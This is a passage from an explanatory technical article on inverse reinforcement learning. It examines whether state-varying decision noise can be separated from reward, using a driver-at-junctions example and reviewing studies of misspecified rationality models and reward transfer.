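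The only real data came from a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Movements simulated with the fitted costs looked convincingly like the real ones. Nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so this comparison can test whether the model reproduces the behaviour but not whether the fitted costs are right.

Schultheis and colleagues compared their method with constant-noise versions of itself, not with MCE. With a quadratic reward, MCE also implies a constant spread, so it would probably make similar mistakes. But the noise in MCE is in the choice of command, whereas in the constant-noise versions it disturbs the movement. A direct comparison would have to give MCE the same information about the body.

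### Junctions X and Y again

We can test these causes on the driver who turns right 95% of the time at X and 60% at Y, although turning right saves one minute at both. Entropy weights fit this driver by making Y about seven times as noisy as X, but they could fit any other pair of percentages above 50% equally well.

A planner with a fixed depth treats the two junctions alike if the time is saved immediately after each one. The driver could be less reliable at Y only if the minute at Y is saved further down the road, for instance at a traffic light beyond the driver's planning horizon. A map would show where the minute is saved.

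If turning right saves a minute every day, inattention can't explain errors at either junction, because a driver who knows this has nothing to find out. Suppose instead that the saving varies, and that the percentages refer to mornings when it is exactly one minute. If attention takes the same effort at both junctions, the whole difference in errors between them must come from habit. Over all mornings, the driver would then have to turn right much more often at X than at Y, for example about 87% of the time compared with 36%. We could test this using the driver's log.

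Noisy muscles could make the driver take the corner at Y less smoothly, but they would not make the driver choose the wrong road.

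## Can noise be told apart from reward?

With a single temperature η, we can't infer the size of the rewards from behaviour, because multiplying the rewards and η by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged. This hardly matters, since we can set η to 1 without changing how the rewards compare with each other. If the fitted reward is 0.4 for a minute saved and 0.1 for a hill avoided, avoiding a hill is worth 15 seconds at any η.

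Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, deal with the same ambiguity in two-player games. They estimate the ratio of the reward weights to the temperature, then separate the two by assuming an overall size for the weights. If the assumed size is ten times too large, so is the estimated temperature, but the relative weights are still right. The method works only if the features vary enough to determine every weight and the players don't choose uniformly at random.

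When each state has its own entropy weight μ(s), fixing one overall unit is no longer enough.

### Any noise pattern fits if the reward is free

Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any positive weights μ(s) and any function V of the state. The proof by Cao and colleagues that ordinary MCE can reproduce any such policy also works with μ(s) in place of η, because each step uses the weight of only one state. The reward becomes

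r(s,a) = μ(s) ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ].

This makes Q(s,a) equal to μ(s) ln π(a|s) + V(s), so the softmax of Q(s,a)/μ(s) is the policy we started with. Every pattern of noise is therefore compatible with every such policy, so no amount of data can rule out any pattern.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the standard result that only the values V(s) remain free when the analyst knows the temperature. Unknown weights add one more free number for each state.

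The freedom in μ(s) does more damage, because it changes the value gaps:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = μ(s) ln( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ).

V cancels out of this equation, but μ(s) doesn't. Since μ(s) is positive, the action that the driver takes more often is always the better one. We can therefore tell from the driver's behaviour which turn is better at each junction, but not whether more is at stake at one junction than at another.

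van der Laan and colleagues prove that if the temperature is known, an analyst can compare the long-run values of two policies by using the logarithm of the observed policy in place of the unknown reward. The unknown V adds the same amount to both values, so it cancels. With entropy weights μ(s), the replacement becomes μ(s) ln π(a|s), which the analyst can't calculate without knowing the weights.

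### Which junction should an adviser correct?

Turning right saves one minute at both junction X and junction Y. The driver turns right 95% of the time at X and 60% of the time at Y. Suppose a navigation system can make the driver always turn right, but at only one of the junctions. The expected gain per visit is the share of left turns multiplied by the value gap. The rows below use different units of reward, so gains can be compared only within a row.

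| Explanation of the same behaviour | Gap at X | Gap at Y | Gain from correcting X | Gain from correcting Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver cares more about time at X | 2.94 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| The driver is noisier at Y | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The two corrections are worth almost the same if the driver cares unequally, but correcting Y is worth eight times as much as correcting X if the driver is unequally noisy. If the driver passes X twice as often as Y, the system should correct X under unequal caring, for a gain of 0.29 compared with 0.16, and Y under unequal noise, for a gain of 0.40 compared with 0.10.

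In general, the gain per visit at Y divided by the gain at X is 1.10 × μ(Y)/μ(X). The log determines the 1.10 but not the ratio of the weights, so the adviser could defend either choice as consistent with every recorded turn.

Both rows treat left turns as mistakes. If the driver has good private reasons for them, as in the economists' model, correcting them at either junction does harm. Always turning right lowers such a driver's average payoff per visit by −μ(s) ln π(right|s). With a weight of 1 at both junctions, that is 0.05 at X and 0.51 at Y, so correction does more harm at Y, the junction that seemed to need it more. Tran and colleagues make the general point that two methods may generate the same policy even though reward, shocks and constraints mean different things in each.

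### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

So far, the driver has followed a softmax rule. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could infer without assuming any particular rule. It describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer knows the person's policy π exactly and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

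Every reward fits the person's policy π when paired with some planner, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. So whatever policy an assistant adopts to help the person, there is some reward that fits the behaviour and under which the assistant's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, doesn't rule out some absurd pairs of planner and reward, because these pairs are very simple when measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner just produces the policy π. In another, the planner maximises immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Given a program for π, either pair takes only a little extra code. No pair that fits can be much simpler, because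 any such pair must contain enough information to produce π.

A second pair of planner and reward also produces the same behaviour as the true pair. Its reward is the true reward with the sign reversed, and its planner reverses the sign again before acting. Its program is hardly longer than the true pair's, but it describes a person who wants the opposite of what the real person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

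The conjecture is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. A full account of human biases is certainly long, but that matters only if it is longer than the shortest program that produces human behaviour. Biases help cause that behaviour, so the shortest program may have to include them, in which case the reasonable pair could be among the simplest. A similar argument would also count against using simplicity in physics. A "law" that the recorded history of the world happens is hardly more complex than the shortest program that generates that history, yet simplicity still seems to help physicists find laws.

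This reply doesn't rule out the mirror image, which is about as simple as the true pair even if the true pair is the simplest. But we can exclude it with the modest assumption that people choose what they want more often than what they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough to infer the rest from data. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and how irrational they are, and often agree. Since behaviour alone can't justify these judgements, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

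A softmax with positive weights is one such assumption. It excludes the mirror image, because the more frequent action must be the better one. It also excludes the planner that ignores the reward, since a softmax driver with no reward would choose uniformly at random. The remaining problem is much smaller than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but the softmax may be too strong an assumption. If a chess player holds a false belief and usually picks the blunder, a softmax model will rank the blunder as the better move.

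Observing the person in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an arbitrary planner could treat each environment differently. Separating noise from reward therefore requires assumptions about the planner, the reward or both. ILEED's proof, for example, assumes that different states draw on overlapping skills, and studies of movement can rely on separate measurements of motor noise. Several other assumptions could identify μ(s).

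### Features with the same worth everywhere

If a minute is worth the same at X and Y, and nothing else differs between the turns, the value gaps are equal and Y must be about seven times as noisy as X. More generally, when the choice doesn't affect later decisions, shared feature weights w imply

μ(s) ln( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = w·( φ(s,a) − φ(s,b) ).

This works with one feature but can fail with two. Suppose the right turn at Y also has a 20p toll. If the driver doesn't mind the toll, Y is seven times as noisy as X. If 20p is worth 52 seconds to the driver, the right turn at Y is only slightly better than the left, and the two junctions are equally noisy. With two actions in each state and two or more features, there are more unknowns than equations, however many junctions the driver visits.

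A third road can help separate noise from reward, because noise shrinks all the log-odds at a junction by the same factor and so doesn't change their ratios. Suppose two junctions each offer a default road, a faster road that saves two minutes and a cheaper road that saves £1. At the first junction, the log-odds of choosing the faster and cheaper roads over the default are 2 and 1 respectively. At the second, they are 0.5 and 0.25. Both pairs imply that a minute is worth £1 to the driver, so the analyst can conclude that the driver is four times as noisy at the second junction. If the log-odds there were 0.5 and 1 instead, noise alone could not explain the difference, and the driver's tastes would have to differ between the junctions.

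Economists have compared data sources in this way since the early 1990s, when Swait and Louviere, among others, studied the scale (inverse temperature) of logit models. However, a driver who cares a quarter as much about both time and money at the second junction behaves exactly like one who is four times as noisy there. The analyst assumes that the driver cares equally about them at both junctions.

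Researchers who study consumer choice disagree on this point. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* examines the view that many apparent differences in taste are differences in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others, and compares models on ten data sets. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, reply that only the product of scale and taste can be estimated from choices. When a model with a random scale for each person fits better, they attribute the improvement to a more flexible distribution for that product. Although the dispute concerns differences between people, the same product appears when one person's noise differs between states.

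### Something that changes only the noise

Hess and Rose don't extend their criticism to models that link scale to a measurable feature of the person or the choice. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe such models, in which the choice task can change the noise while preferences stay the same.

Suppose the driver turns right at X 95% of the time when alone and 80% of the time when a passenger is talking. If the passenger affects only the driver's concentration, the value gap is the same in both cases. The log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39, so the driver is 2.1 times as noisy with a passenger.

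This compares X with itself. Comparing X with Y requires a further assumption, such as that the driver is equally noisy at any two junctions with the same traffic, number of lanes and company. The assumption that the passenger affects only the noise could also be wrong. The driver may enjoy the conversation and be in less of a hurry, which would reduce the value gap. Hess and Rose warn that even models that include measured causes of noise can confuse noise with differences in taste that the analyst has left out.

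### Actions whose reward is known

Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, such as an outside option worth zero. Rawat and Rust explain that this determines all the other rewards when the transitions, discount factor and temperature are known. It doesn't determine μ(s), however. If a* is the known action, then for any set of weights the equation

V(s) = r(s,a*) + γ E[ V(s′) | s,a* ] − μ(s) ln π(a*|s)

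has a solution for V, and the remaining rewards follow from it. van der Laan and colleagues generalise the assumption by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy, but that is still only one restriction per state.

Identifying μ(s) requires knowing the *difference* in reward between two actions. Suppose a driver can choose between two car parks that are identical except that one is £1 cheaper. If the driver picks the cheaper one 73% of the time, the noise level is £1. If the same driver picks the cheaper one only 62% of the time from a similar pair across town, with the same £1 difference, the noise level there is about £2.

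The car parks may not be identical, and someone who is careless about parking may still be careful about roads. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward of the known action is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still recover the wrong rewards and mispredict behaviour in new circumstances. An error in the assumed difference in reward changes the noise estimate in proportion. If the cheaper car park is worth only 50p more to the driver, because it is slightly less convenient, the true noise level is half the estimate.

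Games come closest to meeting this assumption, since players share a known goal. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which researchers assume that a server wants only to win the game, and use that goal to infer what the server believes about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. A server with a false belief could look noisy to an analyst who assumed that servers' beliefs were accurate.

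### The same person in a changed environment

Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst who observes behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or sometimes under two discount rates, can recover the reward up to a constant. They assume that the reward is the same in both cases and that the temperature is known. If the unknown weights μ(s) are also the same in both, then subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

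μ(s) ln( π(a|s)/π̃(a|s) ) = γ E[V(s′)] − V(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[Ṽ(s′)] + Ṽ(s),

where the tilde marks the second environment. With n states and k actions, this is a set of nk linear equations in 3n unknowns: the weights and the two sets of values. The overall scale and a constant always remain free, which leaves 3n − 2 numbers to determine. With three or more actions per state there are enough equations. With two actions and more than two states there aren't, and the analyst needs a third environment. Having enough equations still doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because some of them may repeat information.

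This method can't help at junctions X and Y, because both turns at each one lead to the same road. A change further along that road affects both turns equally, so it doesn't change the driver's choices.

Observing behaviour as a deadline approaches can replace observing it in several environments. Cao and colleagues show that in a task of fixed length, changes in behaviour towards the end can identify an unchanging reward up to a constant, provided the final reward is known and different actions lead to sufficiently different places. If the noise in each state also stays constant over time, every extra time step adds observations without adding unknowns. But noise is especially likely to change as a deadline approaches. For example, drivers get tired, and chess players make more mistakes when they run short of time.

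### Stakes that an experimenter varies

An experimenter can change what is at stake and see how strongly the person responds. Changing the minutes saved at Y can't distinguish the two explanations, which gave the same forecast when the city retimed the lights. The stake needs to be worth the same to the driver at both junctions, and money is the obvious candidate.

Suppose the experimenter pays the driver £1 for every left turn at either junction, and right turns at Y fall from 60% to 36%. The log-odds there have fallen by 1. The two explanations then make very different predictions for X:

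| | Right turns at X | Right turns at Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 95% | 60% |
| After, if the driver cares more about time at X | 87% | 36% |
| After, if the driver is noisier at Y | 1% | 36% |

If noise is equal, the payment also lowers the log-odds by 1 at X. If the driver is about seven times less noisy at X, the payment lowers the log-odds there by about 7. The driver would refuse the money at X 87% of the time in the first case and 1% of the time in the second, where a minute would be worth less than £1 to them. Twenty visits would be enough to tell these rates apart.

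Experiments with payments seem the most convincing way to separate noise from how much the driver cares, but the payment must not change the noise. Under rational inattention, people look more carefully when more is at stake, so a payment could make the driver less noisy. Such experiments are also hard to run with many experts. A hospital can't pay doctors to choose a worse treatment, and when prices or workloads change without an experiment, other things usually change too.

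### Response times

Hess and Rose expect that scale and taste can be separated when a second kind of measurement also depends on scale. The time someone takes to decide is a possible example. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a set amount, the threshold. If evidence accumulates at rate v with variance σ² per unit of time, and the threshold is B, then

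log-odds of the better option = 2vB/σ²

average decision time = (B/v) × (share of better choices − share of worse choices).

Suppose v is proportional to the value gap. If the driver cares more about time at X but has the same threshold and σ at both junctions, decisions at X should take about 0.6 times as long as at Y. If the gaps are equal but the driver is hasty at Y, with a lower threshold there, decisions at X should take about 33 times as long. Even rough timings could distinguish these cases.

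Confusion is harder to detect than haste. Noisier evidence at a junction means a higher σ, but dividing v, B and σ by the same number changes neither the choices nor the decision times. A driver who finds Y confusing therefore behaves exactly like one who finds it clear but has less at stake there and uses a lower threshold. Response times can separate haste from low stakes if σ is the same at every junction, but they can't separate confusion from low stakes unless the analyst also knows how the threshold varies between junctions.

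## What does a wrong noise model do to the inferred reward?

An analyst can't separate noise from reward using behaviour alone, so they have to assume something about the noise, usually that it is the same in every state. If that assumption is false, how much it distorts the inferred reward depends largely on whether the noisy states are also the ones where the expert's choice affects a particular feature.

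### A minute and a toll

Suppose a driver values saving a minute and avoiding a certain toll at 1 unit each. The driver faces choices about time only at confusing junctions, where they pick the faster road 60% of the time, and choices about the toll only at simple junctions, where they avoid it 95% of the time.

With a temperature of 1 everywhere, the inferred weights are the log-odds of these choices, 0.41 for the minute and 2.94 for the toll. The toll therefore appears to be worth about seven minutes. This model fits the driver's choice frequencies exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from the log.

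Now suppose that decisions about time and decisions about tolls are each split evenly between the two kinds of junction. The driver makes the correct choice in 77.5% of decisions about each feature, so both inferred weights are 1.24 and their ratio is right. The forecasts are now wrong at every junction, but the errors do not bias the weights towards either feature.

| Share of decisions at confusing junctions | True worth of the toll | Inferred worth of the toll |
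|---|---|---|
| All time decisions, no toll decisions | 1 minute | 7.3 minutes |
| 75% of time decisions, 25% of toll decisions | 1 minute | 2.3 minutes |
| 50% of each | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 50% of each | 2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

As the last row shows, an even spread doesn't always preserve the ratio. A driver who is already right 95% of the time at simple junctions can't improve much when the stakes double, so the model underestimates how much more the toll matters. It still ranks the two features correctly. The distortion is much smaller when noise varies less. If the noise levels were 0.7 and 1.4, a twofold difference like the rough upper estimate from the chess endgames, the inferred worth in the last row would be 1.9 minutes.

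Decisions that trade one feature against the other are a useful check. If one road saves the minute and the other avoids the toll, a driver who values them equally will choose each road half the time at any noise level. The model in the first row predicts that the driver will avoid the toll 93% of the time, so a few dozen such decisions would expose the error.

### Is it worse to set β too high or too low?

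A single rationality coefficient β (the inverse temperature) that is right on average will be too high at confusing junctions and too low at simple ones, and one of these errors may do more harm than the other.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people teaching a robot to cross a grid of coloured squares. The reward was a weighted sum of features showing each square's colour. The simulated people could demonstrate a path, choose the better of two paths, or decide when to stop the robot. The model treated each type of feedback as a softmax choice.

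To estimate β, the researchers asked each simulated person to pursue four known rewards and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then used five more pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 candidates. They scored the inferred reward by how much true reward the robot lost by acting on it.

When people were very noisy, fitting β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and nearly as well as knowing the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Part of the theoretical explanation is that a high β makes mistakes look like strong evidence. If someone makes a choice that gives up 2 units of reward, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−2β) under the true reward. This limit is 14% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 5, so one mistake can almost rule out the true reward. A high β also concentrates belief on fewer rewards, which makes the robot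 overconfident.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is safe with a perfect chooser, because the true reward then maximises the likelihood at any β. This is incorrect as stated, because with two options, a reward that exaggerates the gap between them always makes the right choice more probable than the true reward does. But a weaker argument supports the same conclusion. With k options, the true reward gives the best one a probability of at least 1/k, so a correct choice can never count as heavily against the true reward as a mistake can.

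Fitting β reduced the loss for simulated people whose systematic bias was to be short-sighted or to pay too much attention to extreme rewards, but not for those who were too optimistic or pessimistic. For extremely short-sighted people, a softmax could match the behaviour almost perfectly, yet the inferred reward was worse than one inferred with the correct model of the bias. Almost every candidate reward fitted the behaviour equally well.

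Underestimating β can hinder learning when the robot chooses what to ask. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed β was 1 for all three learned less, largely because it chose its questions badly.

Seven real people also gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult, but people answered the comparisons almost perfectly. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen those inferred from comparisons. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

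In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry, but it depended on the amount of data. Their method estimates a probability distribution over rewards and normally needs the user to supply β. They simulated experts with four values of β, from random to optimal behaviour, and trained the method on each expert with each of the four values. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the expert and the learned policy gave to the best action.

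With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed that the expert was noisier than they were. With more demonstrations, the assumed β explained more of the variation in the results, though slight underestimation still seemed safer than overestimation. A low β makes each recorded action weaker evidence, which helps when there is only one demonstration and it could be misleading. Ghosal and colleagues inferred each reward from five pieces of feedback, so the small amount of data may also explain part of the asymmetry they found. Bajgar and colleagues measured action probabilities, so their test doesn't directly show how wrong the inferred rewards were.

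Ghosal and colleagues let β differ between types of feedback, but neither study varied it between states. Two studies described earlier come closer. In the simulated arm movements of Schultheis and colleagues, the assumption of constant noise distorted the inferred costs. Noise and the cost of effort both grew with the size of the command, the pattern that biases the toll. In the Borlänge car trips, allowing noise to vary hardly changed the inferred reward. This would be expected if left turns and extra links were spread fairly evenly across noisy and quiet places, although the true penalties are unknown.

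### Which errors leave the reward usable?

With unlimited data, misjudging a β that is the same in every state changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine which other errors are harmless. In their setup, the analyst assumes one rule linking reward to behaviour, the demonstrator follows another, and the analyst finds a reward that reproduces the behaviour exactly. They judge this inferred reward by two standards. The looser one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

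Under the stricter standard, MCE is robust only to a wrong temperature. So is Boltzmann rationality, in which people plan as if they will make no errors later. Boltzmann rationality is robust to many more errors under the looser standard. The reward inferred with it has the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability.

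A Boltzmann-rational driver whose temperature varies by state meets this condition, because noise never makes a worse turn more likely than a better one. The inferred reward therefore has the right optimal policies, but it can fail the stricter standard. For the driver who values the right turn equally at X and Y but is noisier at Y, the inferred reward correctly favours turning right at both junctions, but it ranks always going wrong at X below always going wrong at Y, although the two are equally bad.

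MCE is less robust, because the entropy bonus can make a worse action more likely than a better one. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the errors it tolerates under the looser standard, but a varying entropy weight can be an error it doesn't tolerate. Suppose a driver can take a direct road with a reward of −4.5, or another road to a fork where either of two equally good streets gives a total reward of −5. The direct road is the best route. With an entropy weight of 1 at the start and 2 at the fork, the driver takes the direct road 29% of the time and each of the other two routes 35% of the time. MCE with a temperature of 1 makes the probability of a route proportional to exp(its reward), so it reproduces this behaviour exactly but infers that each of the other routes is better than the direct road by ln(0.354/0.292) = 0.19.

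These results also require a reward flexible enough to reproduce the behaviour. If the reward has only a few shared features, even a reward inferred under Boltzmann rationality can imply the wrong best action. Suppose the driver with separate time and toll decisions also meets one rare junction, where one road saves two minutes and the other avoids the toll. Saving two minutes is worth more to the driver than avoiding the toll, but under the weights inferred from the common junctions, the two minutes are worth 0.81 and the toll 2.94. A few visits to the rare junction would hardly change those weights.

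### How small errors become large ones

Checking whether an inferred reward has the right optimal policies gives only a yes or no, so it can't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a very wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance between rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, scale what remains to length one, and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

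For junctions X and Y, the distance between the true gaps (1 and 1) and the fitted ones (2.94 and 0.41) is 0.32. If the driver were only twice as noisy at Y as at X, the distance would be 0.16. In this example, the error in the reward therefore grows gradually with the difference in noise.

A small error in the policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous behavioural model, including MCE, two rewards can be nearly the maximum distance apart and still produce almost identical policies. This happens when the person hardly cares what they do. At a temperature of 1, a driver who prefers the right turn by 0.01 units turns right 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers the left turn by the same amount turns right 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the policy is enough to mistake one for the other. Fixing the overall size of the reward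 doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all of that size can lie in parts of the reward that don't affect choices.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that such indifferent people are probably rare. But high noise makes a person who does care look nearly indifferent. Over 20 visits, the chance that left turns will outnumber right turns is 13% at Y and negligible at X. If they do, a model with free rewards will infer that left is better.

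Small errors in the discount factor can also have large effects. IRL can't determine the function V of the state that enters the reward as γE[V(s′)] − V(s). Suppose one road leads to a place where V is 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.90, V adds 900 to the reward for taking the road and subtracts 1,000 one step later. The later loss is discounted to 900, so the two cancel. With the same reward but a discount factor of 0.91, the later loss counts as 910, and the net loss of 10 could outweigh a true value gap of 1 between roads. Skalse and Abate prove that, for MCE and most other models, no error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

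These are worst cases, and their values of V may be absurd. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could rule out some of these cases, provided the restriction still allows the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* also cites experiments by Chan and others in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

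### Using the reward somewhere else

An inferred reward that predicts behaviour perfectly in one environment can still lead to wrong choices in another, as the example of the driver with separate time and toll decisions shows. On the original roads, maximising the inferred reward means saving the minute and avoiding the toll, which is what the driver wants. Then the city builds a toll bridge that saves five minutes. The bridge is worth 4 units more to the driver than the free road, but the inferred reward adds only 2.03 for the five minutes saved and subtracts 2.94 for the toll. A navigation system that maximises this reward will avoid the bridge on every trip.

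The model also wrongly predicts that the driver will use the bridge 29% of the time. The driver would use it 84% of the time if the turn-off were as confusing as the earlier time junctions, and almost always if it were simple. This error could not be detected from the original log because the driver never had to choose between saving time and avoiding the toll.

A correct noise model doesn't guarantee safe transfer either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* proves that, if the reward can depend on the next state, a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities can rank policies in the opposite order under another, even if the probabilities differ in only one state. For example, if a level crossing is open 90% of the time, a driver's choices depend only on the average reward over open and closed days. Many combinations of rewards share that average but give different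 forecasts if the crossing starts closing half the time.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that ambiguity by assuming that the analyst knows the average reward in each state under some reference policy. They study how errors in a reward learned in a source environment affect a policy trained in a target environment. The obvious method learns the reward first and then plans with it, so any error from the first stage carries directly into the second. Solving both problems together removes the main effect of one such error, the failure of the fitted source values to satisfy their Bellman equation.

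The comparison used a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest target temperature, solving the problems together reduced the mean squared error in the target state values from 83 to 6.7, but the reward lost by the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. In this simulator, then, large errors in value can have little effect on which treatments a policy chooses.

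The analysis assumes the source expert follows a softmax policy with a known temperature. With unlimited data, both methods converge to the same answer, so solving the problems together can't correct a wrong noise model.

Hao and colleagues set the source temperature to 1 "without loss of generality", by measuring rewards in units of that temperature. If the analyst misjudges an expert's single temperature, only the scale of the reward is wrong, which doesn't affect a planner that simply maximises reward but does affect one that keeps some randomness. Suppose the analyst believes the expert's temperature was £1 and wants the new policy to have a temperature of 20p. The analyst therefore sets the target to 0.2 times the expert's temperature. If the expert's temperature was really £2, the new policy will have a temperature of 40p, and will choose an action that is better by £1 only 92% of the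 time instead of 99%.

If the expert's temperature varies by state, the inferred rewards have no common unit. A saving of £1 counts as 1 where the temperature is £1, but as 0.5 where it is £2. A planner in the new environment adds these numbers as if they were in the same unit, so it will give up a saving of £1.50 in the noisier state to gain £1 in the other.
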